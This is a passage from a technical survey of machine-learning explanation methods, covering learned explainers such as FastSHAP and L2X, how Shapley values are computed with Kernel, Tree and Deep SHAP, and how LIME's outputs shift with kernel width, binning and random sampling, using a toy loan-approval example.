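The program removes a feature by replacing it with zero or with its average value. It computes the shares ωᵢ for every training input, then trains a network to output matching shares âᵢ. The training minimises the average of Σᵢ ωᵢ × log(ωᵢ / âᵢ). With N training inputs and p features, this takes N × (p + 1) queries, or 40,000 for a lender with 10,000 applicants and three features.

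CXPlain works on any model it can query, but it needs the true answers to measure the model's error. Schwab and Karlen note that anyone who has the true answer for an input can calculate its shares directly, so the network is meant for inputs whose true answers aren't known yet.

For (1, 1, 1) and the lender that requires both features, removing either income or debts raises the error from 0 to 1, so the shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. For the lender that accepts either feature, removing one feature at a time doesn't change the error, so every Δᵢ is zero and the formula for the shares divides zero by zero. The network can't learn about features that substitute for each other, because the numbers it trains on don't contain that information.

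### Predicting Shapley values without seeing them

Shapley values do take combinations into account, since they average a feature's effect over all orders of adding features, but computing them for a large training set would be very slow. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train a network to predict them without ever showing it one. Let v(S) be the target's output when only the features in the set S are known, and let φᵢ(x) be the network's attribution for feature i. Training minimises

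average over x and S of ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x) )²

where the sum covers the features in S. In other words, the attributions of any set of features should add up to the change in output that the set produces. No single list of numbers can usually manage this for every set. But if the program draws the sets with particular probabilities, and all the attributions together must equal the total change, the numbers with the smallest average error are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, solves this problem afresh for each input. FastSHAP solves it once for all of them.

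If the network's estimates don't add up to the true total, FastSHAP can divide the difference equally among the features. Suppose the network outputs 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1 for our applicant. These sum to 0.7 and the true total is 1, so each feature gets another 0.1, which gives the correct values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Jethani and colleagues prove that this step never moves the estimates further from the true values.

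The network's accuracy is hard to judge from its loss. Even those correct values give an average squared error of 1/6 for this applicant, because they credit income alone with 0.5, but income changes nothing without low debts. A sensible check is to compute Shapley values the slow way for a sample of inputs and compare them with the network's output. Jethani and colleagues did this on census, news and bankruptcy data. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 queries per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. Sampling estimates can keep improving with more queries, whereas a trained network's accuracy is fixed.

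FastSHAP doesn't need the target's gradients, but by default it estimates v(S) with a surrogate model trained to predict the target's outputs from partly hidden inputs. The surrogate's errors therefore carry over into the explanations.

### Masks for a frozen image classifier

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, call their two networks the Explainer and the Explanandum (Latin for "the thing to be explained"). The Explanandum is an image classifier whose weights stay fixed. The Explainer takes a photograph and outputs one mask per class, with values near 1 for pixels to keep and near 0 for pixels to hide. Training combines the masks of the classes in the photograph into a single mask m and minimises

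L = L_c + λ_e·L_e + λ_a·L_a + λ_tv·L_tv

- L_c is the classifier's error on the photograph seen through m.
- L_e is low when the classifier is undecided about everything that m hides.
- L_a keeps the masks small, within a minimum and a maximum area.
- L_tv penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the masks smooth.

The λs set the weight of each term. The program must send gradients back through the classifier to learn how to change a mask, so the method is model-specific, although the paper's subtitle is "Black Box Attributions".

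| Method | What the network outputs | What training needs from the target | Needs true answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | The k most informative features | Output probabilities | No |
| CXPlain | Each feature's share of the rise in error | Outputs | Yes |
| FastSHAP | Shapley values | Outputs | No |
| Explainer and Explanandum | A mask for each class | Outputs and gradients | Yes |

The masks separate classes well. On photographs containing a cat, the classifier gave "cat" an average probability of 73%. With the cat mask applied, the average was 61%, and with the dog mask it was 6%. With RISE, which builds its maps from random masks, the averages were 50% for cat and 42% for dog.

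Stalder and colleagues also compare the masks with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, which is weaker evidence. Their masks had a pixel accuracy of 74.6% on one dataset, but a mask that hides the entire photograph scored 66.3%. A classifier may also rely on something outside the object. For trains, the mask included the tracks, and the other methods also highlighted them, probably because most training photographs of trains show tracks. A mask that matched the train's outline perfectly would not have shown that the classifier may rely on the tracks.

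### When training pays for itself

Jethani and colleagues timed FastSHAP on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs. Training took 694 minutes, after which 1,000 explanations took about two seconds. KernelSHAP needs no training but took 454 minutes to explain the same 1,000 images, so FastSHAP takes less total time for more than about 1,500 images. On Imagenette, a smaller dataset of larger photographs, the threshold is about 135. An auditor with 50 disputed images would finish sooner with KernelSHAP.

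Grad-CAM needs no training and explained the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 23 seconds. FastSHAP would have to explain about two million images before its total computing time, including training, matched Grad-CAM's. Anyone who has the gradients therefore needs a reason other than total computing time to train an explainer, and the quality of the explanations could be one. As the pixels that each method ranked highest were removed, the classifier's accuracy averaged 0.42 for FastSHAP and 0.52 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. The two methods scored almost the same on Imagenette.

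*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to larger targets, training an explainer called AHA directly on two scores that researchers use to judge image explanations. Deletion is the target's average probability as pixels are removed, starting with the most important, and insertion is its average probability as they are added to a blank image. The table gives results for an image transformer. MDA optimises the same kind of scores separately for each image, and TIS runs the transformer on many subsets of the image's patches.

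| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.014 |
| TIS | 0.14 | 0.64 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.16 | 0.61 | 13.645 |
| AHA, one pass | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three extra training steps on the image | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.547 |

AHA has an advantage on these scores because it was trained on them. A single pass of AHA beat both MDA and TIS on one of two other measures and came slightly behind MDA on the other. AHA is fast, but it needs gradients through the target, as Stalder's Explainer does.

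*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images, which may call a banana yellow whatever colour it is in the picture. Its explainer, Seq2SHAP, estimates how far each word and image region pulls the answer towards the one the model would give from the text alone. FastSHAP queries the model being explained throughout training, which takes too much compute for a model this large. Seq2SHAP instead runs the model on a fixed batch of masked inputs, computes rough Shapley values from the results, and trains on those. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also trains an explainer on precomputed estimates, but for text classifiers.

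For an 8-billion-parameter model, Seq2SHAP took 0.13 seconds per explanation, while KernelSHAP took 23.4 seconds with 1,500 runs of the model and 3.3 seconds with 200. On a dataset that Seq2SHAP had not trained on, its results had a correlation of 0.989 with those from 1,500-run KernelSHAP, compared with 0.994 for the 200-run version. These correlations are for one overall score per answer, which measures reliance on text. Seq2SHAP's training loss targets that score directly, so the high correlation doesn't show that its attributions for single words are as accurate. Seq2SHAP isn't model-agnostic, because it reads the target model's activations for every explanation.

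### When the choice of features gives away the answer

Suppose L2X may pick one feature to explain the lender that approves only when income and debts both meet its requirements, and that the other features are marked as hidden. No single feature is enough to establish an approval. But the selector reads the whole application, so it can compute the decision and pick the co-signer for every approval and income for every refusal. The predictor can then match the target perfectly by checking which feature is visible, even though the explanation for every approval is the co-signer, a feature the target doesn't use.

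Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed that this happens in practice in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). When they trained L2X on handwritten digits, it identified 96.0% of them from one pixel each. They also proved that whenever the answer is certain and there are at least as many features as classes, this kind of joint training can reach its best score with at most one feature per input.

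Their test, EVAL-X, trains a separate predictor on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because features are hidden at random, the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the answer, and the predictor has to learn from the visible values. The explainer REAL-X trains its own predictor the same way. INVASE, in the table, trains its two networks together, as L2X does.

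| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so the pixels L2X selected contained almost no information about the digit by themselves. An earlier test, ROAR, can miss this because it retrains a model on the explainer's selections, and the new model can learn the same code. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked four explainers by whether the selected regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X had 3.57.

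Joint training can also leave out a feature that decides which other features matter. In one of the paper's examples, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death. The selector can pick the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, and the predictor can infer the blood result from that choice, so the explanation omits the blood test. In three simulations of this kind, L2X picked the deciding feature in 24% to 62% of cases and REAL-X always did, but REAL-X also picked more irrelevant features than INVASE.

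The film reviews are a milder case. The target model generally gave the same verdict when it saw only L2X's ten words, and it couldn't have learned a code because it wasn't trained alongside the selector. But a selector that can predict the verdict on a mixed review can pick "boring" if the verdict is negative and "captivating" if it is positive. This might be why people did slightly better with ten words than with whole reviews. The words reveal the verdict but may make the evidence seem more one-sided than it was.

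FastSHAP chooses its sets of features at random, so its network can't send a code through them. Some label leakage remains, though, since Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues mention a later version, FastSHAP-KL, that addresses it. A frozen target can't learn a code either, but a mask can still exploit the target's weaknesses. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training pixel by pixel would let an explainer find tiny patterns that happen to sway the target. AHA therefore ranks whole regions during training and varies their size and position.

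### New inputs and new targets

A learned explainer's output looks just as tidy when the input is unlike anything in its training data. FastSHAP is guaranteed to produce exact Shapley values only with unlimited training data, and only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as that data. To flag unreliable explanations, Schwab and Karlen train several copies of CXPlain on random resamples of the data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Even five copies gave a useful signal of which importance scores were wrong. But the test images were handwritten digits from the same collection as the training images, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, on which all the copies could make the same mistake.

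Changing the model being explained is at least as serious a problem, because the explainer still describes the old model. Schinagl and colleagues retrained an image classifier after adding a white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses, and the classifier learned to rely on the circle. AHA, trained on the original classifier, highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. A few extra training steps on the image, using the new classifier's gradients, moved the highlighting to the circle. But a user has to suspect a problem before running these steps, because the map from the single pass looks reasonable.

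Retraining may matter less when two target models are similar. Schinagl and colleagues took an AHA explainer trained for one image transformer and applied it to a related one. The gap between insertion and deletion scores (larger is better) fell from 0.715 to 0.650, but three extra steps raised it to 0.739. They used only images that the models classified correctly, where both models probably rely on the same object. Someone checking for hidden flaws cares about harder cases like the white circle.

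Some recent work on tabular data aims to avoid training an explainer for each target. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) works towards a pretrained model that can estimate feature importance on a new table with no further training. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds the explainer into the target, so that one model, ShapPFN, outputs a prediction and its Shapley values in the same pass. ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so a lender would have to replace its existing model to use it.

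## How do the two kinds compare when they estimate the same quantity?

Shapley values allow a fairer test of what internal access adds, because an explainer can either estimate them by querying the target model or compute them from its internals. Comparing a decision path, a heatmap and a LIME chart reveals little about this, since they differ in so many other ways. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed several ways of doing both, under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Access to the internals can save a great deal of computing time, but the user still has to decide what the values should measure, and that decision can change the explanation completely.

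### The Shapley formula

The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members in the early 1950s. Here the members are features and the winnings are the target's output. Let M be the number of features and v(S) the target's output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

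The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all M! orderings in which the features in S come before i and the others come after it.

An applicant (1, 1, 1) applies to the lender that requires both a stable income and low debts. If we average the output over all eight inputs whenever a feature is unknown, the calculation for x1 has four rows.

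| Features already known | v before adding x1 | v after adding x1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| x3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes add up to 0.375. The same calculation gives 0.375 for x2 and 0 for x3. The base value is 0.25, the output with no features known.

Lundberg and Lee list three properties that an attribution should have:

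- Local accuracy: the base value and the attributions add up to the target's output. Here, 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 + 0 = 1.
- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the input gets no credit. In their 2019 paper on trees, Lundberg and colleagues restate this as giving zero to any feature that never changes v, such as the co-signer here.
- Consistency: if the target changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, whatever else is known, its attribution doesn't fall. Saabas values lack this property.

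Among attributions that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three properties. This is a good reason to prefer them once the value function v is fixed, but the theorem doesn't determine v or show that one number per feature is enough to explain a prediction.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values match people's intuitions. In one story, three men share a prize of one dollar for each correct answer given by the best of them. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they win $5, and the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with other methods. But the participants knew how the prize worked, so the study is evidence about fair division more than about understanding an unfamiliar model.

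### What an absent feature means

Few models accept an input with features missing, so an explainer has to put something in their place. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) distinguishes three choices. A baseline replaces absent features with fixed values, such as zeros. A marginal average replaces them with values from many background inputs, regardless of the known features. A conditional average uses only values that are consistent with the known features.

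The background data determine what the explanation compares the applicant with. The table shows three choices for the same approved applicant, (1, 1, 1).

| Background | Base value | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight inputs | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| All features set to zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One refused applicant, (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. In the last row, low debts get all the credit because both applicants have a stable income. Access to the model's internals can't show which row a user needs, and an explainer that can only query the model can calculate all three.

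Some backgrounds produce useless attributions for certain questions. Suppose an applicant, (0, 1, 1), asks why they were refused, and the explainer sets absent features to zero. The output is 0 for every set of known features, so every attribution is 0. With all eight inputs as background, x1 gets −0.375 and x2 gets +0.125, which at least identifies the missing income as the problem.

Conditional averages raise a different difficulty, because they can give credit to an input the model ignores. Suppose that in the lender's data, people have a co-signer exactly when they have low debts, and that half of each group has a stable income. Knowing whether someone has a co-signer then reveals whether their debts are low. For (1, 1, 1), the conditional Shapley values are about 0.42 for income and 0.17 each for debts and the co-signer, although the lender never looks at the co-signer. A marginal average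 gives the co-signer 0, so it seems better for explaining what the model uses, but it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a co-signer with high debts.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional average, then approximate it with the marginal average by assuming the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's query-based method, makes this assumption by default. An explainer that works on any model can still depend on an assumption about the data.

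### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP is LIME with one particular weighting. It chooses subsets of features to keep, fills in the rest from the background data, and averages the target's outputs to get v(S) for each subset. It then fits a linear model to these averages, giving each subset the weight

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

"M choose |S|" is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the linear model must match the target exactly on both. With these weights and no penalty on complexity, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

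LIME gives more weight to variants closer to the original input, while the Shapley kernel gives the most weight to subsets with very few or nearly all of the features. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five has about 0.0014. A subset with one feature shows what that feature does alone, and a subset with all but one shows what the missing feature adds to the rest.

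The weighting can change the explanation. Suppose a stricter lender requires all three features and approves our applicant. A linear fit with equal weights on all eight patterns gives each feature 0.25 and predicts 0.5 for this applicant, while the model's real output is 1. Kernel SHAP, with zeros as the background, gives each feature one third, and these add up to 1.

With few features, a program can try every subset and get values that are exact for the chosen background data. R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP* describes a version that does this for up to eight features. With more features, the program samples subsets, and its estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if the features' effects add up, the program needs only about as many suitable subsets as there are features to get the exact answer.

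By default, the SHAP software package evaluates 2M + 2,048 subsets of features per explanation, where M is the number of features. For a model with 333 features, that is 2,714 subsets. With 100 background rows, the model has to produce more than 271,000 outputs to explain one prediction.

### Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP

Tree SHAP avoids these queries by reading the tree. To find v(S), the algorithm starts at the root. If a test uses a known feature, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch. If the feature is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it.

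Suppose the tree tests x1 and then x2, and half of the examples pass each test. Only one leaf outputs 1. When no feature values are known, that leaf contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Learning that x1 is present removes the first factor and doubles the contribution to 0.5. Learning that x2 is also present doubles it again to 1. The co-signer feature isn't on the path, so knowing its value doesn't change the contribution.

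Repeating this walk for every subset would take too long, because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Tree SHAP covers all the subsets in one walk. At each branch, it tracks the proportion of subsets that would continue that way, with a separate tally for each subset size because the Shapley weights depend on size. When it reaches a leaf, it uses the tallies to credit every feature on the path. If the path tests a feature twice, Tree SHAP undoes the earlier tally before adding the new one.

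For T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D, the running time grows with T × L × D², compared with T × L × M × 2ᴹ for separate walks, where M is the number of features. A model with 1,000 trees, 64 leaves per tree and a depth of six needs on the order of 2.3 million steps, whether the data have 20 features or 2,000.

No comparable shortcut gives exact values for neural networks in general. Deep SHAP uses the network's structure to approximate them. It compares the actual input with a reference input and, for each unit, divides the change in output by the change in input, a ratio Lundberg and Lee call a multiplier. It then multiplies these ratios backwards along each route through the network, as in the chain rule for derivatives, and adds the products. Given several reference inputs, the software averages the results.

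Deep SHAP's approximation depends on how the network computes its output. Suppose one network adds x1 and x2 and checks whether the sum exceeds 1.5. With a reference of all zeros, the sum rises from 0 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 0.5. Each feature adds 1 to the sum, so Deep SHAP correctly gives each 0.5. Another network checks whether 2·x1 + x2 exceeds 2.5, which gives the same output on all eight inputs. Its sum rises from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is one third, and Deep SHAP gives x1 two thirds and x2 one third. Kernel SHAP gives each feature 0.5 for both networks.

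The error may be small in practice. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, ran Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP on one neural network with 13 yes/no features. On 12 randomly chosen inputs, both closely matched the values from a third method. But this was a small test, and the features were independent because the data contained every combination of them exactly once.

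### The cost of using queries

Lundberg and colleagues compared computing time on a model that predicted kidney failure from 333 features, using records of 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients. They counted an estimate as low-variance if its standard deviation over repeated runs was below 1% of the tenth-largest feature effect. They calculated that reaching this standard by querying the model would have taken almost two CPU days for the paper's basic explanations and over three CPU years for its interaction values. Tree SHAP has no sampling error, so it needs no repeated runs.

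With zeros as background, ordinary Shapley values don't distinguish the lender that requires both features from the one that accepts either, and neither did LIME's equal-weight fit. An interaction value, which gives credit to a pair of features, does distinguish them. The value for x1 and x2 is positive for the first lender and negative for the second. With 333 features, there are 55,278 pairs.

Two days of CPU time is inconvenient, but the work can be split across several processors. The paper's introduction states that low-variance results for its smallest dataset would take years, but this is true only of the interactions. However, the two-day estimate assumes a single background row, and averaging over 100 rows would multiply the number of queries by 100.

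Lundberg and colleagues also compared eight explainers on three kinds of model and three datasets, and they report that Tree SHAP did better than the alternatives across 21 measures of their own design. Two of these, local accuracy and guaranteed consistency, are properties that exact Shapley values have by definition, and another is running time. Others are more independent tests of how the output changes when the top-ranked features are removed or kept. The clearest advantages of internal access here are speed and the absence of sampling error, and neither depends on the choice of measures.

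### Why the standard software can give two answers

The two explainers may give quite different numbers when run on the same model with the SHAP package's default settings. Some of the difference comes from sampling, but under those defaults the explainers also estimate different quantities.

| Setting | Tree SHAP's default | Kernel SHAP's default |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for absent features | Training counts stored in the tree, if the user supplies no background data | Background data that the user supplies |
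| Output explained, for a yes/no XGBoost model | Log-odds | Whatever the supplied function returns, often a probability |
| Features that can get credit | All | Ten, since version 0.47 |

Changing a setting removes the last two differences, but the first matters more. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes the version that uses training counts as the most widely used, and warns that this version can give different explanations for equivalent trees.

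Suppose that among ten past applicants, four have both a stable income and low debts, four have neither, one has only a stable income and one has only low debts. Two trees approve people who have both, but they test the features in opposite orders. The table shows explanations for the approval of someone with both.

| Explainer | Base value | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training counts, tree tests x1 first | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
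| Training counts, tree tests x2 first | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Ten applicants as background, either tree | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the tree that tests x1 first, only applicants with a stable income reach the test for debts, and four of those five pass it. If x1 is known and x2 isn't, the tree therefore gives 0.8, the correct conditional average. If x2 is known and x1 isn't, it gives 0.5, because half of all applicants pass the first test. The correct conditional average is again 0.8, since four of the five applicants with low debts have a stable income. The estimates from the stored counts thus differ only because of where the two features are in the tree.

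Unlike the Saabas heuristic, Tree SHAP averages over all orders of adding features, but the order of the tests can still affect v itself. The arithmetic is exact in every row of the table, and only the quantity being computed changes. In this example, the default does not compute the exact conditional expectation, although Ferrere and colleagues describe it as doing so.

Supplying background data to Tree SHAP fixes this, and the SHAP package then switches to the marginal average automatically. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) prefers this version because it can use the whole training set to fill in a missing feature, instead of only the examples that reached one test. The running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and the package's developers suggest 100 to 1,000. Kernel SHAP's estimates should approach Tree SHAP's values as it tries more subsets, provided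 that both explainers use the same background and explain the same output, and that Kernel SHAP is allowed to give credit to every feature. Tree SHAP is therefore a good way to check whether Kernel SHAP's query budget is large enough.

More background data doesn't always make Kernel SHAP's results steadier. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varied the background from 25 rows to as many as 1,600, and in some cases used the full training set. Disagreement over the top three features didn't fall with every increase. With the full training set, it rounded to zero on a diabetes dataset but stayed at about 9% to 13% for some methods on a German credit dataset. Kernel SHAP was also sampling subsets of features, so the background data may not have caused the disagreement.

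### Faster methods of both kinds

Both kinds have become faster since 2019. For trees, *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reduced the running time's dependence on tree depth D from D² to D, although Wettenstein and colleagues report that the method suffers from numerical errors. Their own method treats each of the other features as known with probability p, computes the average effect of adding feature i, and averages that effect over all values of p from 0 to 1.

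For the three-feature model with all eight inputs equally likely, adding x1 raises the output by 0.25 if x2 is unknown and by 0.5 if it is known. If x2 is known with probability p, the average effect is 0.25 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p. Averaging this over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 0.375. A program can compute this average to the limit of the computer's precision using only eight fixed values of p, even for deep trees.

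On 12 XGBoost models, this method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on an ordinary processor, and 3.8 to 58 times as fast for interactions between pairs of features. XGBoost's developers have adopted the code, and the SHAP package calls XGBoost for its default explanations of such models, so many users get the speed-up without changing anything. However, the speed-up applies to the version that uses training counts, which can still give different explanations for equivalent trees.

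Part of the problem with queries is that Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to outputs that often depend on combinations of features. Fumagalli and colleagues add terms for these combinations, then divide each term's coefficient equally among the features in it. With zeros as background, the three-feature model is exactly x1 × x2, so the single term has a coefficient of 1, and x1 and x2 each get 0.5. However, the program must evaluate more subsets than there are terms, and a model with 333 features has over 55,000 pairs.

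An older method avoids fitting a term for every pair of features. Whenever the program tries a subset, it also tries the one made up of all the features the first leaves out. Researchers knew that this improves Kernel SHAP, but not why. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that it gives exactly the same estimates as fitting the pair terms. If the model has no interactions among three or more features, those estimates can be exact even though the program hasn't tried every subset.

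Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine queries with the tree methods. They query the target on random subsets, fit a collection of trees g to the results, and compute the Shapley values of g exactly from its structure. They then use queries that g was not trained on to estimate what it missed:

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(g) + φᵢ(v − g)

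The closer g is to v, the less is left to estimate by sampling. With 40 queries per feature, the method's average squared error over eight datasets was 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, the best earlier method. A sampling method's squared error usually falls in proportion to the number of queries, so Kernel SHAP would need about 6.5 times as many to match this result. If the same gain held for the kidney model, the computation would take about seven CPU hours instead of two CPU days.

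That gain may not carry over to every target. On the datasets with 30 or more features, Witter and colleagues used random forests as targets because they needed exact values for comparison and could compute them only for trees. The new method also uses trees, which can probably approximate a forest more easily than they can a large neural network. With few queries, the method did worse than Kernel SHAP because its trees had too little data to learn from.

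The correction term also makes Witter and colleagues' method safer than a common shortcut. Wettenstein and colleagues cite work in which researchers train a tree model g to imitate a black box and then run Tree SHAP on g. These values are exact for g, but any error in g carries over into the explanation of the target. Witter and colleagues' method needs further queries for each explanation, but its estimates approach the target's own Shapley values even when g is a poor match.

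## How far do settings and chance change the explanation?

With enough queries, an estimate of a Shapley value converges to a number that someone could in principle calculate exactly. LIME's coefficients also converge, but to values that depend on its settings, which are more often the software's defaults than the user's choices. Before they converge, the coefficients also vary from run to run.

### Kernel width

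The kernel width, σ, in LIME's weighting formula controls how much close variants count relative to distant ones. An example is the applicant (1, 1, 1) and the lender that requires both a stable income and low debts. If the squared distance equals the number of removed features, k, each variant has weight exp(−k/σ²), so removing one more feature multiplies the weight by q = exp(−1/σ²).

Fitting a linear model to all eight patterns with these weights is the same as fitting it to a population in which each feature is present with probability p = 1/(1 + q), independently of the others. In that population, the average output is p among inputs with x1, because they also need x2, and 0 among inputs without it. Because the features are independent, the coefficient on x1 is the difference between these averages:

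coefficient on x1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

For the lender that accepts either feature, the two averages are 1 and p, so the coefficient is 1 − p.

| Kernel width σ | x1's coefficient if the lender requires both | x1's coefficient if the lender accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

None of these rows is wrong. A very wide kernel averages over all the patterns, while a very narrow one shows what would happen to this applicant if they lost only x1. The quality of the fit doesn't show which width is right. As the kernel narrows from very wide to 0.5, the weighted R² rises from 0.67 to 0.99 for the lender that requires both features, but falls from 0.67 to 0.04 for the one that accepts either.

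### What LIME computes with unlimited samples

For tables, LIME's coefficients measure the effect of being in the input's own range of values. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what these coefficients approach as the number of variants grows. Their target was the easiest possible one, a linear model f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b. Their result can be rearranged as

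βⱼ = aⱼ × (average xⱼ inside the input's range − average xⱼ outside it)

where both averages are over LIME's weighted variants. The aⱼ are the target's gradient, so each coefficient is proportional to the gradient, and a feature that the target ignores gets zero. This is reassuring, but less so than it sounds, because the factor in brackets differs between features. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features have equally strong effects.

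The factor can also be zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the width from 1 to 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation while x₁ stayed. Extra samples only bring the estimate for x₂ closer to zero. Even with unlimited variants, the surrogate usually has a local error, meaning that its output for the input being explained differs from the target's.

That analysis simplified LIME's sampling and weights. A follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), studied the default software and found that the kernel width can't reduce a linear target's coefficient to zero, but the number of ranges can. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input has the value 1. With the default four ranges, that value falls between 0 and 5, where the average is 2.5. The other three ranges average about −0.83, so LIME multiplies the target's coefficient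 by the difference, 3.33. With five ranges, the value falls between −2 and 2, where the average is 0. The other four ranges also average 0, so LIME's coefficient is zero, however strongly the target depends on the feature. In an experiment with ten features, going from four ranges to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

For nonlinear targets, the kernel width matters again and can even change a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel to avoid this, and they consider the default, which depends only on the number of features, satisfactory. For the lender that requires both features, the default would give x1 a coefficient of about 0.56, close to the wide-kernel value of 0.5. A wide kernel makes the explanation more stable but much less local.

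Suppose a decision tree outputs 1 for applicants whose income and savings are both in the top quarter, and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with a top-quarter income and bottom-quarter savings gets 0, and small changes to either feature don't change the output. With a very wide kernel, LIME gives income +0.25 and savings −0.08. The income figure is correct as an average over all levels of savings, but it's a strange explanation for this applicant, whose savings are the obstacle. Garreau and von Luxburg regard such credit as an artefact, and expect it to be less visible when there are many features.

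The results for text are somewhat better. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, studied a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave large coefficients to these three words and almost nothing to the rest. For linear models, each word's coefficient was roughly proportional to its actual contribution. But changing the kernel width could reverse a coefficient's sign. In one example, the coefficient for "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default width is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

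### Differences between runs

LIME usually draws its variants at random, so two runs with the same settings can give different explanations. If it samples n of the three-feature lender's removal patterns with equal weight, the coefficient on x1 varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. That is 0.05 for 100 variants and 0.007 for 5,000, the software's default. Halving the noise takes four times as many queries. Because x1 and x2 have the same true coefficient, each is equally likely to rank above the other at any sample size.

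In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on a random forest trained on artificial data with eight features. A tree divided the inputs into six regions, and three features decided the label in each region. They ran LIME 100 times on one input per region and recorded the top three features from each run. The selection varied between runs. In several regions, LIME mostly picked the features that the tree used to divide the inputs instead of those that decided the label there. For one input, sampling variants of it with a tenth of the usual spread mostly corrected this, so the cause in that case was a setting rather than chance.

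Some explanations barely varied. LIME chose the same three words for one newsgroup message in every run, and its explanations of a random forest that imitated the COMPAS risk score were also consistent. Stability also depends on the type of model being explained. On German credit data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports LIME stability scores of 0.791 for a random forest and 0.636 for LightGBM, which builds its trees one after another. Higher scores mean more stable explanations. A user therefore needs to check LIME's stability on the particular model and input.

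*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compared LIME with Kernel SHAP on a random forest that predicted income from 12 features. Across 120 people, the median correlation between the feature rankings from two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP. Relative to the total attribution, the credit for age varied about five times as much between LIME runs as between Kernel SHAP runs. But Kernel SHAP used 60,000 outputs from the forest (1,500 subsets of features, with 40 background rows for each), compared with 5,000 for LIME.

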